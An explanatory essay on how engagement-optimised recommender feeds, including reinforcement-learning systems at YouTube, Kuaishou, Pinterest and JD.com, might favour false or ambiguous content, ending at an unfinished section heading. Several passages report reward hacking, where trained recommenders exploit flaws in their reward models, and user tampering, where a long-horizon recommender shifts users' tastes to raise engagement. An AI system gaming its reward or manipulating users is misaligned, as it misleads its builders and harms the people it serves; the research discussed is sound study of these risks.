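# Engagement optimisation by reinforcement learning and the blurring of true and false content

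## How feeds learn from engagement, and what it means to blur true and false

Engagement optimisation means building a social media feed so that users react to it, keep watching it or come back to it. A recommender is the software that chooses and orders the items in the feed. Platforms judge those choices by engagement, which is users' recorded clicks, likes, shares, replies, watch time and return visits. Critics argue that a feed built this way will tend to favour posts that are false, or that leave viewers unsure whether they are looking at fact, fiction, satire, a staged scene or AI output. Some make this argument about reinforcement learning (RL) in particular. In RL, a system learns from the results of its past actions to choose actions that maximise its total reward over time.

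Arvind Narayanan argues in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that platforms optimise for engagement mostly for practical reasons. A company wants advertising revenue and loyal users, but it can't use either goal directly to choose which post to show one person at one moment. It can use engagement, because every post in a feed produces some feedback, even if the user only swipes past. Platforms measure engagement differently. Until 2012, YouTube favoured videos that people were likely to click on, which made clickbait thumbnails common. It then switched to expected watch time. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time. Engagement-based feeds are usually compared with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting anyone's reaction.

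### One request to a feed

When a user opens an app, the recommender has a fraction of a second to fill the screen. Scoring every post on the platform would take too long, so it first gathers a pool of candidates. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) report in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* that Pinterest's home feed draws about 2,000 candidates for each request. X's pool holds roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user follows, according to Li and Gao (2026) in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*.

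A model then estimates how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or otherwise engage with each candidate post, based on how similar people responded to similar posts. These estimates are rough. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The estimates work much better in aggregate, where they can identify posts that will appeal to many people.

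The recommender next combines the predictions into one number, the engagement score:

S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, and wₖ is the weight the platform gives that reaction. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top, usually after some adjustment so that one account or topic does not fill the screen. Li and Gao point out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. X has published its weights, but most platforms keep theirs private.

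Suppose a feed ranks two posts about a bridge (the numbers are invented). One is a council notice that the bridge will close for repairs, with predicted probabilities of 0.10 for a like, 0.02 for a share and 0.01 for a reply. The other is a clip of the bridge swaying alarmingly, which may or may not be genuine, with probabilities of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. If a like is worth 1, a share 4 and a reply 10, the notice scores 0.28 and the clip 0.72, so the clip goes first. If the platform counts only likes, the notice goes first, by 0.10 to 0.08. Neither calculation takes into account whether the clip is genuine.

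### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

Feeds that rank by engagement can learn in quite different ways, and these differences affect how the feeds might come to favour false content.

The simplest method is supervised learning. Engineers take a log of past recommendations and the reactions to them, and adjust a model until its predictions match the log. The model is trained only to predict reactions. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, call such objectives "myopic" because predicting the next item does not directly improve the user's longer-term satisfaction. The log is also incomplete, since it records reactions only to posts that an earlier recommender showed.

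Bandit methods close part of that gap by experimenting. The system makes a choice, receives a reward (the number that training is meant to increase) and sometimes tries options whose value is not yet known. Zhou and colleagues built a bandit system for Pinterest that chooses weights in the scoring formula separately for each request. It controls two weights with seven settings each, which gives 49 combinations. To collect training data, they had the system pick combinations at random for some traffic and recorded whether the user saved at least one item and whether the user saw at least one item in a related-content view. The trained system picks the combination with the best expected result for each request. The calculation does not include anything the user does on a later visit.

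RL brings the later steps in. Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian technology company VK, set out a music feed in these terms:

- The state is what the system knows about the listener, here the history of tracks and reactions so far.
- The action is the next track it recommends.
- The reward is 1 if the listener likes the track, plus a tenth of the fraction played, so a liked track heard to the end earns 1.1.
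- The policy is the learned rule that maps the state to the next track.

After each track the state changes, because the history now includes that track and the reaction to it. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The reward at step t is rₜ, and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Matveev and colleagues use 0.9. Suppose the system can play either a familiar favourite or a new track. The listener will like the favourite and hear it to the end before leaving, for a return of 1.1. The listener will half hear the new track and not like it, for a reward of 0.05, but it leads to two tracks that the listener likes and plays in full, for 1.1 each. That session returns 0.05 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.1, or about 1.93. A system that counts only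 the immediate reward plays the favourite, while an RL policy that has learned how such sessions tend to go plays the new track.

The horizon is how far ahead rewards count. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward thirty steps away has about 4% of the weight of an immediate one; with γ at 0.99, it has about 74%. The length of the sequence also limits the horizon. In the VK design, a session covers only an unbroken run of recommended tracks, so a listener who comes back the next day adds nothing to the return. A bandit is the special case with a horizon of one step, so Pinterest's system, which is a bandit, sets γ to zero.

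A recommender that optimises over a longer horizon can gain reward by changing its users. In the bandit setting, the system takes the user's state as given with each request. Under RL, today's recommendation helps determine tomorrow's state, and some states yield more reward than others. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use a diagram of states, posts and rewards to show that a recommender which maximises the sum of rewards has an incentive to influence the user's future states so that later engagement comes more easily. They note that no system can make someone addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could shift a person gradually. Researchers call it user tampering when a recommender learns to change opinions or tastes because this raises later engagement. Carroll and colleagues caution that a system with this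 incentive may never find the strategy, because of limited data, too little training or a weak model.

Outsiders can't always tell which kind of learning a feed uses or needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two checks that Facebook's in-house RL platform applied to a proposed problem. If nothing known about the user helps to predict the user's next state, RL adds nothing to a supervised score. If no feature of the state both responds to the system's action and predicts the reward, a bandit is enough. Deciding whether to send a notification qualified as an RL problem, because much of a notification's value arrives long after the decision. A system that uses RL does not necessarily optimise long-term reward. Matveev and colleagues observe that some deployed systems use RL only to make one model agree with another's scores. YouTube, by contrast, has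 used RL with a discounted return to nominate videos.

### Where truth could enter

None of these quantities measures whether a post is true. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists some of the main predictions behind the posts Facebook recommends. They all concern user behaviour, such as how long a user will look at a post and whether the user will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it or join a group. Likewise, Rawat describes the reward on Facebook's RL platform as a weighted sum of business metrics, with weights that the engineers supply. A model may well use an account's name or a post's topic as a clue, and the clue may happen to correlate with accuracy, but training keeps it only if it helps to predict or raise engagement.

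Truth can then affect ranking in two ways. One is through its correlation with reactions, if people on the whole react more to accurate posts, or less. The direction of that correlation is hard to work out from first principles. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (2024) models readers of misinformation sites and finds three possible patterns. Readers who prefer accuracy and pay close attention will engage more with a site's true stories. Readers who prefer accuracy but pay less attention may engage more with its false ones, because the site can use feedback to draw them in. Readers who prefer inaccurate stories will engage with those directly. The same amount of engagement with a false story could therefore come from people who want falsehoods or from people who don't, and a recommender trained on the clicks would treat both alike.

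The other route is a rule that someone adds by hand. Meta keeps posts that break its Community Standards or Recommendation Guidelines out of the candidate pool, and it removes or demotes posts that a model predicts are objectionable under its policies. Even rules that look mild can have large effects. In Narayanan's simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting the chance of a user seeing the post by 10% barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. He warns against reading much into the exact figures. How much false content a live feed carries depends on both its rules and its engagement score, and researchers who observe only the finished feed will struggle to separate the two effects.

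### Three claims and their measures

People who say that engagement optimisation blurs true and false may mean any of the following:

- False content gains exposure. The feed shows users more misinformation, meaning false or misleading content whether or not anyone meant to deceive, than they would otherwise see.
- Ambiguous content gains exposure. The feed shows more posts whose status as fact, fiction, satire, staging or AI generation is unclear to the viewer.
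- Discernment falls. People become worse at telling true items from false ones.

False content can spread, be believed, or be hard to tell from true content, and evidence of one of these is often not evidence of another. If users recognise that a post is false and reply only to mock it, the post may gain exposure without fooling anyone. A feed of obvious satire can be full of untrue statements without being ambiguous.

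To measure exposure to false content, most researchers rate sources instead of posts. One widely used set of ratings comes from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites on nine criteria. A post that links to a poorly rated site counts as coming from a low-credibility source. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) cites evidence that the ratings are stable over time and agree with other rating sets, and Li and Gao note that a rating is already available when a post is new, before anyone has judged its claims. But the method excludes posts that don't link to rated sites, including most home-made video and plain text.

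The more serious weakness is that a rating describes the publisher, while untrustworthy sites print some true stories and reputable ones print some misleading ones. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, give the example of a *Washington Post* headline reporting that vaccinated people made up most Covid deaths. This was correct, and to be expected once the great majority of the country was vaccinated, even if vaccinated people remained at much lower risk. On Twitter, the article circulated disproportionately among people who also shared anti-vaccine stories from unreliable sites, but source ratings would count all their shares of the article as reliable news.

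Fact-checked claims avoid this problem, since a checker has looked at the statement itself. But checkers are more likely to choose rumours that have already spread widely, so a sample of checked claims can make falsehoods seem to spread more than they do. Checking is also slow, and much of a post's audience may have seen it before the verdict.

Ambiguous content is harder to measure because ambiguity depends on the viewer as well as the post. Researchers commonly rely instead on labels from the creator, the platform or a detection tool that mark an item as AI-generated. These labels only show how the item was made. An AI-generated cartoon of a talking cat confuses hardly anyone, while a staged quarrel filmed on a phone may confuse most viewers and carry no label. A count of AI-generated videos is therefore at best a rough guide to how much content leaves people unsure.

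To measure discernment, researchers show people a mix of true and false items and ask which they believe. The score is the share of true items believed minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 70% of the true items and 30% of the false ones scores 40 points. If that person becomes warier of everything and believes only 45% of the true items and 20% of the false ones, the score drops to 25, even though they believe fewer false items. The subtraction is useful because it separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to trust or doubt everything.

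The main problem with these tests is that people asked to judge a headline are thinking about accuracy, while people scrolling through a feed may not be. Presentation matters too. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), a meta-analysis of such tests, found that people were more sceptical of headlines in a social media format, with a picture and an introductory line, than of plain text. A single test also measures only people's level of discernment. To show that a feed has lowered it, researchers need to compare people who used different versions of the feed, preferably in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions.

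## Where reinforcement learning is used in live feeds, and what its builders measure

Most large feeds still rank posts with supervised predictions. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) write in *RecoMind* that reinforcement learning (RL) remains scarce in very large live recommenders because exploring hundreds of millions of items is hard and rebuilding a working pipeline around RL is expensive and risky. Rawat likewise finds that field applications are rare and that few are adequately documented.

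Even if only a few companies use RL in their feeds, those feeds can reach a great many people. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou uses an RL-trained system for about a quarter of recommendation requests, after testing it on feeds with 400 million daily users. Nearly everything known about such systems comes from papers by the companies' own engineers, which show that some feeds use RL but not what proportion of all feeds do.

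### YouTube's REINFORCE system

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example, a system that picked candidate videos for YouTube users from a catalogue of millions. After each video, a neural network updated the system's state, a list of numbers summarising the user's current interests. The reward came from clicks and watch time.

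The engineers trained the policy with REINFORCE, a general RL method. After each recommendation, the method adds up the discounted reward that followed and makes that recommendation more likely in proportion to the total:

change in policy ∝ Rₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy recommends video aₜ to a user in state sₜ, and Rₜ is the discounted reward from time t onward. The last term, ∇ log π, is the direction in which adjusting the model raises this probability.

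REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained also produced the training data. A program learning a computer game can meet this condition by playing millions of games against itself, but YouTube could not, because it had to show recommendations to real people. It collected data every few hours, and much of the log came from other recommenders running on the site. The log therefore contained too many examples of whatever the systems that produced it favoured.

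Suppose an older system showed video A to 80 users and video B to 20, and both groups enjoyed what they saw equally. Without a correction, training would strengthen A four times as much as B. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each example by an importance weight, π/β, where π is the new policy's probability of choosing that video and β is the older system's. If the new policy currently gives each video a 50% chance, each A example is weighted by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each B example by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The 80 A examples and the 20 B examples then each have a total weight of 50. YouTube had not recorded β for all its recommenders, so the engineers trained a second model to estimate it from the log.

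An exact correction would also include the ratio for every later recommendation and account for the new policy bringing users into different states. The product of these ratios varies too much to be useful, so Chen and colleagues kept only the first. In effect, their system learned which video would lead to the most reward if the older recommenders made all the choices afterwards. It is therefore badly suited to discovering a long plan for changing someone's tastes, which would need several unusual recommendations in a row. Matveev and colleagues relax this limit by keeping several ratios, and estimate from logged music data that this raises the total reward.

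The "top-K" in the paper's title refers to a second correction. A YouTube page shows several videos at once, but standard training tends to concentrate on the single best one. If the system makes K independent draws, a video with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. The correction multiplies each example's contribution to training by the rate at which this chance grows with π, which is K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With ten slots, the multiplier is about 9 for a video that the policy picks 1% of the time and about 0.02 for one that it picks half the time. Training therefore soon stops promoting a video that is almost sure to appear anyway, and can promote others instead.

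In a live test, the top-K correction raised view time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%.

Public argument about the system centred on a remark by Minmin Chen, the paper's first author. Chen said at a conference in February 2019 that YouTube could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. The *New York Times* quoted this in a feature about a young man whose YouTube viewing had drawn him towards the far right. In *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, Ditum (2019) found the remark sinister and described an algorithm "called Reinforce" that would expand people's tastes to keep them on the site.

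One reply is that REINFORCE is only the name of an algorithm and has nothing to do with reinforcing anyone's opinions. The computer scientist Ronald Williams introduced it in 1992, long before YouTube existed. "State" is also a technical term, and a user's state changes after any video, including a harmless one about gardening.

This reply addresses the vocabulary but only part of the worry. Chen was describing a system designed to broaden what people watch because this increases their total viewing, and its reward doesn't distinguish a new interest in gardening from a new interest in conspiracy theories. The remark isn't evidence that YouTube's system led people to either.

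### How Kuaishou builds a reward

Kuaishou's older feed ranked videos by an engagement score, with weights that engineers tuned by hand. The OneRec team found this inaccurate and impersonal, since the same weights applied to everybody. It was also hard to manage, because the company's teams had hundreds of competing objectives.

OneRec replaces most of this with one model that generates recommendations directly. Each video has a three-part code, and the model writes out codes much as a language model writes words. It first learns to predict which videos the old system showed. Imitation alone would leave it no better than that system, so the engineers add RL. For a sample of users, the model generates 512 videos each, and a separate reward model scores every one. The training signal for video i is its score relative to the rest of the group:

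Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In another invented example, four videos score 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Their signals are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely.

Most of the reward is a number called the P-Score. A neural network uses information about the user and the video to predict each kind of reaction separately, then combines what it has learned into this single score. Unlike a fixed formula, the network can give a comment different weight for different people. Engineers still choose how heavily each reaction counts when they train the network.

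Kuaishou adds two more rewards. The first is for codes that match a real video. With this reward, the share of valid codes after RL reached 95%, compared with less than half without it. The second lets the company pursue its own aims, such as limiting a type of video it considers bad for the platform.

The engineers tested the system for a week on 5% of traffic. OneRec alone roughly matched the old feed, changing the time people spent by 0.01% in the main app and 0.06% in the Lite version. The gains of 0.54% and 1.24% appeared when the reward model also chose the best of the generated videos. RL accounts for only some of this improvement. When the team compared OneRec with and without P-Score training, RL added 0.26% to time spent in the main app and 0.22% in the Lite version.

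The choice of reward affected how many videos people watched as well as how long they stayed in the app. In one experiment, the team rewarded only the predicted chance of a view. With 32 generated videos per request, RL moved time in the app from 0.10% below the old feed to 0.39% above it, but the number of videos viewed fell from 4.18% below to 9.87% below. Using the P-Score as the reward raised both time and views.

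In *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, released in July 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2027) describe a seven-day live test of a newer version on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil. They gave the model separate components for watch time, shares and new content, and used RL only for watch time. The reward compares how long a user watched a video with that user's own recent viewing, so thirty seconds counts for more from someone who usually leaves after five. Time in the app rose by 0.37%, and the number of users still active after a week rose by 0.19%. Because the test introduced all three components together, it can't show how much of these increases came from RL.

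### When the reward model is wrong

The OneRec team also found that a higher reward did not always mean more engagement. When they trained the model on its own latest recommendations instead of those of an earlier version, the predicted chance of a view rose by 5.61%, but time in the app rose by only 0.04%. They attributed the gap to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model had learned to recommend videos that the reward model overrated.

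Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, ran into a larger version of this problem at JD.com, an online shop. Their reward was a click prediction from the shop's existing ranking model. They first mixed RL with supervised training in fixed proportions. The average predicted score of the top ten recommendations rose from 0.198 to 0.239, but the share of cases in which those ten included the product the user chose next barely changed, from 11.01% to 11.06%. In a two-week A/B test, the main engagement measures did not change significantly. Page views rose by 0.09% and the click-through rate fell by 0.09%.

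Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the logs used to train the ranking model. The logs recorded reactions only to products that the shop had already shown, so the model was less reliable on new and obscure ones and could score a popular but irrelevant product above the right one. Their remedy, AdaGRPO, applies RL only to examples where the recommender does poorly and the reward model appears reliable. The recommender must rank the right product outside its top third, and the reward model must rank that product in its top third and unrelated products in its bottom tenth. In a separate A/B test, AdaGRPO raised page views by 0.43% and time spent by 0.23%, both statistically significant. The two tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so their results don't measure the advantage of one method over the other.

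Although shops differ from social feeds, the recommender systems for both learn from incomplete logs of past reactions. RL maximises a model's estimate of engagement, and more training can raise that estimate without holding people's attention any better. This matters for arguments that assume RL finds whatever holds people's attention. Errors in the estimate may still change what people see, particularly if the reward model overrates things that are already popular.

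### Rewards that reach further ahead

OneRec, one of the largest known uses of RL in a feed, has a reward for each video that does not include anything the user does later, so it lacks the feature that makes user tampering possible in theory. It is among the deployed systems that Matveev and colleagues describe as only making one model match another.

Pinterest's system, RecoMind, does look ahead. Its designers trained a model on 700 million video-feed sessions to predict whether a user would watch, save or hide a video, or leave the app. They then used the model to simulate users, and let an RL policy practise on these before it met real ones. The policy estimates the value Q of showing video a to a user in state s as

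Q(s, a) = r + γ × the best Q available in the next state

The reward r is the predicted chance that the user saves the video, and γ is 0.75, so a reward five videos ahead has about 24% of the weight of an immediate one.

Ben Ayed and colleagues tested this policy on 40 million users against one that always chose the video with the highest immediate chance of a save. Both ranked videos from the same retrieval system, so the test comes unusually close to isolating the effect of a longer horizon. The RL policy raised saves by 3.69%, videos watched by 8.85%, and watches of at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Saves rose the least, although the policy had learned to maximise them. This is probably because a simulated session ended when the user left, so a video that kept someone watching created more chances for saves later. Because the baseline ranked by saves alone, the gain might be smaller over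 a feed that already rewards long watches.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes another Kuaishou system, designed to optimise over a much longer period. It uses RL to build a relationship between a viewer and a creator, from the first click to following the creator and sending paid gifts. The policy sets a weight that moves that creator's posts up or down the viewer's ranking. Weeks may pass between encounters, and the engineers could link only 47% of consecutive encounters from their logs, so they trained another model to estimate the missing states. They report gains in user satisfaction and platform profits. Such a system could in principle reward a creator for slowly winning a loyal audience, whether or not that creator is reliable.

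### Optimisation without reinforcement learning

Many platforms can truthfully say that their feeds do not use RL. X's published ranker, for example, combines predicted reactions using fixed weights. Unlike RL, supervised training does not reward a model for changing what users do. But platforms also optimise feeds in ways other than training.

Engineers also adjust the weights, the candidate pool and the models themselves. They run an A/B test of each new version against the current one, and usually keep whichever does better on the company's chosen measures. If w is the current set of weights, w′ a proposed set, and J the average engagement of users who receive each version, the rule is:

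replace w with w′ if J(w′) > J(w)

The winning version becomes the control for the next test. According to Rawat, YouTube tested its REINFORCE system in stages this way. Repeated over years, these tests form an outer loop of trial and error that selects for higher engagement, whatever method is used to train the model inside it.

In the earlier example, the feed put a council notice first when it counted only likes, and a doubtful clip of a swaying bridge first when it also counted shares and replies. If people stay longer with the second version in an A/B test, the platform will probably adopt it. The feed then favours doubtful clips, although no one used RL or decided to promote them.

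The outer loop can take account of effects that training ignores. OneRec's reward covers one video at a time, but Kuaishou also judged the system by a seven-day measure of whether users keep coming back. Tests on this scale can detect very small differences. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% increase in time spent in the app as statistically significant, and twenty such increases would total about 2%.

Still, A/B testing is much less precise than RL. It compares a handful of versions and usually gives the winner to everyone, while an RL policy can choose among millions of videos for one person at one moment. Testing could make a feed more sensational overall, but it is unlikely to discover which sequence of videos would change a particular person's habits, a kind of user tampering that researchers have studied mainly in simulations. People also read the results of a test and can reject a profitable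 change.

Some systems fall in between. Zhou and colleagues' Pinterest bandit automates part of the retuning by choosing the weights separately for each request. Facebook's RL system for notifications combines the two loops. According to Rawat, engineers screen a new policy on old data, release it to a fraction of users and retrain it every day on the results.

Saying that a feed does not use RL is therefore a good answer to the charge that it has learned to manipulate individuals over time. But repeated testing can also select for engagement regardless of truth, so the same answer is weak when a platform is accused of doing that.

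### What the tests leave out

The live tests mostly report the same kind of behaviour that the systems learned to increase:

| Source | Training reward | Outcomes in the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Clicks and watch time | View time, videos viewed |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Predicted reactions, plus Kuaishou's own aims | Time in app, views, likes, comments, seven-day return measure, share of viral videos |
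| Ben Ayed and colleagues | Predicted saves | Watches, saves, session length, diversity, fairness |
| Xu and colleagues | Predicted clicks | Page views, clicks, time spent, range of product categories |
| Wang and colleagues | Watch time, for the RL component | Time in app, return visits, shares and other reactions, new content |

No team reports whether the content recommended in these tests was true or came from reliable sources. Xu and colleagues report a "hallucination" rate and the OneRec team a "legality" rate, but both concern whether a generated code matches a real item. A code for a fabricated news clip would pass if the clip was on the platform.

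The closest thing to a measure of source quality is Kuaishou's work on viral content farms, accounts that mainly repost and clip other people's videos. Kuaishou found that, without a filter, OneRec showed significantly more of these videos than the old feed did. It changed the reward so that, once the videos exceeded a set share of recommendations, training multiplied their P-Scores by a number between 0 and 1. The change cut the videos' exposure by 9.59% and left watch time and time in the app stable.

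The result shows that a system can improve on its engagement measures while recommending more material that its builders consider poor. It does not show that the material was false, since a clip from a content farm may be accurate. The papers also don't show that RL leaves the amount of false content unchanged. If OneRec had doubled the exposure of false videos while raising time in the app by 0.54%, the published results could have looked the same. Other teams at these companies may track misinformation, but the engineering papers don't reveal whether they do.

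Kuaishou's remedy also suggests that a platform can reduce a known type of bad content without losing much engagement. It worked because the company could tell the system which videos came from content farms. To do the same for false videos, a platform would need to identify them early enough to affect their ranking, which is much harder than recognising a recycled clip.

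## The argument that an engagement reward predictably favours false or ambiguous content

The companies' engineering papers leave open whether optimising for engagement puts more false content in a feed. Many critics think the answer follows from how these systems work, and that nobody needs to measure a feed to know it. Their argument has four premises:

1. The reward counts reactions and does not measure truth.
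2. People can make false or ambiguous items that are cheaper, more novel or more arousing than true ones.
3. The recommender promotes whatever scores highest.
4. Creators copy what the recommender promotes.

If all four hold, an engagement-ranked feed should show more false and ambiguous content than a feed that ignores reactions, and the gap should grow as creators learn what gets engagement. Economists and computer scientists have formally modelled the main steps, but their results depend heavily on what they assume about users.

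### What follows from leaving truth out

The first premise is true, but training can still favour a quality that the reward leaves out. A shop that pays its staff only for sales may end up with polite staff, because politeness helps them sell.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when a quantity left out of a machine's reward falls. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and the reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine cannot raise every attribute at once. One example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

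Suppose each attribute starts at 5, which uses up the limit and gives a total of 20. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the machine maximises its reward by raising those two to about 7.1 each and cutting diversity and well-being to zero. Its reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of optimisation converges, every attribute outside the reward ends at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that gains in one attribute cannot make up for losses in another indefinitely, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

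They list truthfulness among the values that engagement metrics leave out. However, their proof assumes that every attribute uses up the shared resource, so that cutting an omitted one always frees something for the others. Whether this holds for truth is the point in dispute. The theorem applies if a feed can gain reactions by dropping accurate posts, but if accurate posts attract as many reactions as false ones, dropping them frees nothing. Leaving truth out of the reward therefore removes a protection, but it doesn't by itself make the feed less accurate.

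Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding constant the attributes that the reward omits, or revising the reward repeatedly as its effects appear. A platform would need some way to observe accuracy to do either.

### Why false items might score higher

A reporter can publish only what happened, while someone willing to invent can also use imaginary events, so the inventor's most engaging story should score at least as high as the most engaging true one. Inventing often takes less effort too. A person can stage and film a rescue in an afternoon, but can film a real one only by being there when it happens.

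This reasoning assumes that audiences react to invented content as they would to true content, but sometimes they don't. *A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2024) cites work by Pennycook and Rand in which attentive users, whatever their party, mostly declined to share articles from unreliable sites. It also cites Vosoughi and colleagues, who found in 2018 that false stories spread farther and faster than true ones on social media.

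Acemoglu and colleagues reconcile the two findings by separating an article's reliability from how sensational it is. People are less likely to share unreliable articles, but some are sensational enough to go viral anyway. They cite a 2019 analysis by Grinberg and colleagues, in which misinformation spread no farther or faster than true content once the researchers accounted for sensational items. If that is right, engagement ranking favours false content because it is more often sensational, and an equally sensational true story should do just as well.

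False posts can fill the top of a feed even if truth and engagement go together on average, as some defenders of engagement ranking say they may. In an invented example, 100 true posts each have an engagement score of 0.3, while 95 of 100 false posts score 0.1 and the other five score 0.6. The false posts average only 0.125, yet a feed with five places would show the five high-scoring false posts and no true ones.

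Attention on real platforms is uneven enough that a few very engaging false posts could plausibly make up much of what people see. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos get 76% of its views, and the most popular one gets on average 64 times as many as the median. The same unevenness would favour true content if the most engaging posts were true. An average correlation between accuracy and engagement, whether positive or negative, is therefore weak evidence about what most people see.

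### Whose reactions move the ranking

*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) shows how likes and shares could push accurate news down a feed even when nobody intends to mislead. Users in the model want to learn about an unknown quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with a rough estimate, and each news item contains another. Both sets of estimates lie symmetrically around the truth, with most items fairly accurate and a few badly wrong in either direction.

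Users arrive one at a time and see a ranked list. They tend to click items near the top, and most prefer items on their own side of the issue. After reading an item, a user may "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η. The most popular items go to the top of the list for the next user.

The result depends on which users highlight items. Users highlight only items close to their own estimate, and those with extreme estimates are much more likely to do so. In the simplest version of the formula, a user exactly at the centre never highlights anything. The chance of being an active highlighter is 39% for a user one standard deviation from the centre and 86% for a user two standard deviations away.

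Extreme items therefore get more highlights than one would expect from their readership. When η is large, they move up the list, later users click on them because they are near the top, and those clicks keep them there. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding-out the truth". They measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the estimates in the items people click. In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased this distance from 2.4 to 3.6.

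They also prove that a higher η raises engagement, misinformation and polarisation together. The proof relies on the approximation that an item's expected rank falls linearly as its popularity grows, and it assumes that news items are no more scattered than users' own estimates.

The result reverses if people of all views are equally likely to highlight items. Most users' estimates are near the truth, so their highlights lift accurate items, and a higher η then reduces misinformation while still raising engagement. The platform's reward is the same in both versions, so knowing the reward is not enough to predict whether the feed will become more or less accurate.

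Germano and colleagues defend the unequal version with data from over ten million American Facebook users. Bakshy and colleagues, who collected the data, found that shares of political and world news clustered at the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. On this account, weighting likes and shares heavily is mainly a problem for politics.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested a version of this mechanism on hundreds of people. Participants chose an article to click from a ranked list of news and could then highlight it, and their choices changed the list for later participants. In one condition, the ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other condition gave highlights a large bonus and used separate rankings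 for left, centre and right. People in the second condition chose more extreme and more polarised news. Because the bonus and personalisation were introduced together, the experiment can't separate their effects, which the researchers examined individually only in simulations.

The experiment measured how far articles were from the political centre, but not how accurate they were. In the model, the truth lies in the middle, so extreme items are inaccurate. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change when the truth is far from the line that divides the two camps. On a question where one camp is right, promoting its favourite articles could make a feed more accurate.

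Their proposed remedy is an "engagement tax". If a platform has to pay τ for every highlight, it maximises

engagement − τ × number of highlights

A higher tax makes highlights less profitable, so the platform chooses a lower η. The tax is attractive because no official has to decide which posts are true. But it applies equally to likes for accurate posts, and in the version of the model where everyone highlights equally, lowering η would increase misinformation. Germano and colleagues suggest that a more refined tax could cover only subjects such as politics and health.

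### How an unreliable story finds its audience

A recommender also chooses who sees each post. Acemoglu and colleagues study this choice in a model whose users care about the truth. Users can see an article's political slant and how reliable it looks, but not whether it is true. They judge its truth from its reliability and from how well it fits what they already believe. A user can share the article, ignore it or publicly dislike it. A user who shares it gains if it is true and if others pass it on, and loses if it is false or if others dislike it.

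Other things being equal, less reliable articles spread less in this model, but the platform can offset this by choosing who sees them. In a mixed audience, the prospect of being called out by opponents deters people from sharing a doubtful article. Showing the article only to people inclined to agree with it removes this deterrent but makes the audience smaller.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there is a cut-off in how reliable an article is. Below it, the platform gets the most engagement by separating likely supporters from likely opponents. Above it, opponents are less of a problem, and the platform gets the most engagement by connecting everyone. The cut-off rises as society becomes more polarised, so the platform shows more articles only to likely supporters.

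This supports a narrower claim than critics usually make. Engagement ranking helps unreliable articles spread further than they would in a mixed network, but reliable articles still reach the largest audiences. The model also assumes that the platform knows each article's reliability and each user's political leaning. An engagement-trained recommender might reach a similar arrangement without this information, by learning which people share which kind of article.

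The model also suggests that partial moderation can increase the reach of false articles. In one of the paper's examples, a doubtful article reaches half of all users. If a regulator removes 40% of false articles before anyone sees them, users rightly trust the remaining articles more, and the platform can then show a doubtful article to everyone. A false article has a 60% chance of surviving, so on average it now reaches 60% of users instead of 50%. Removing more than half of the false articles, or fewer than a quarter, would reduce their reach.

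### What creators do in response

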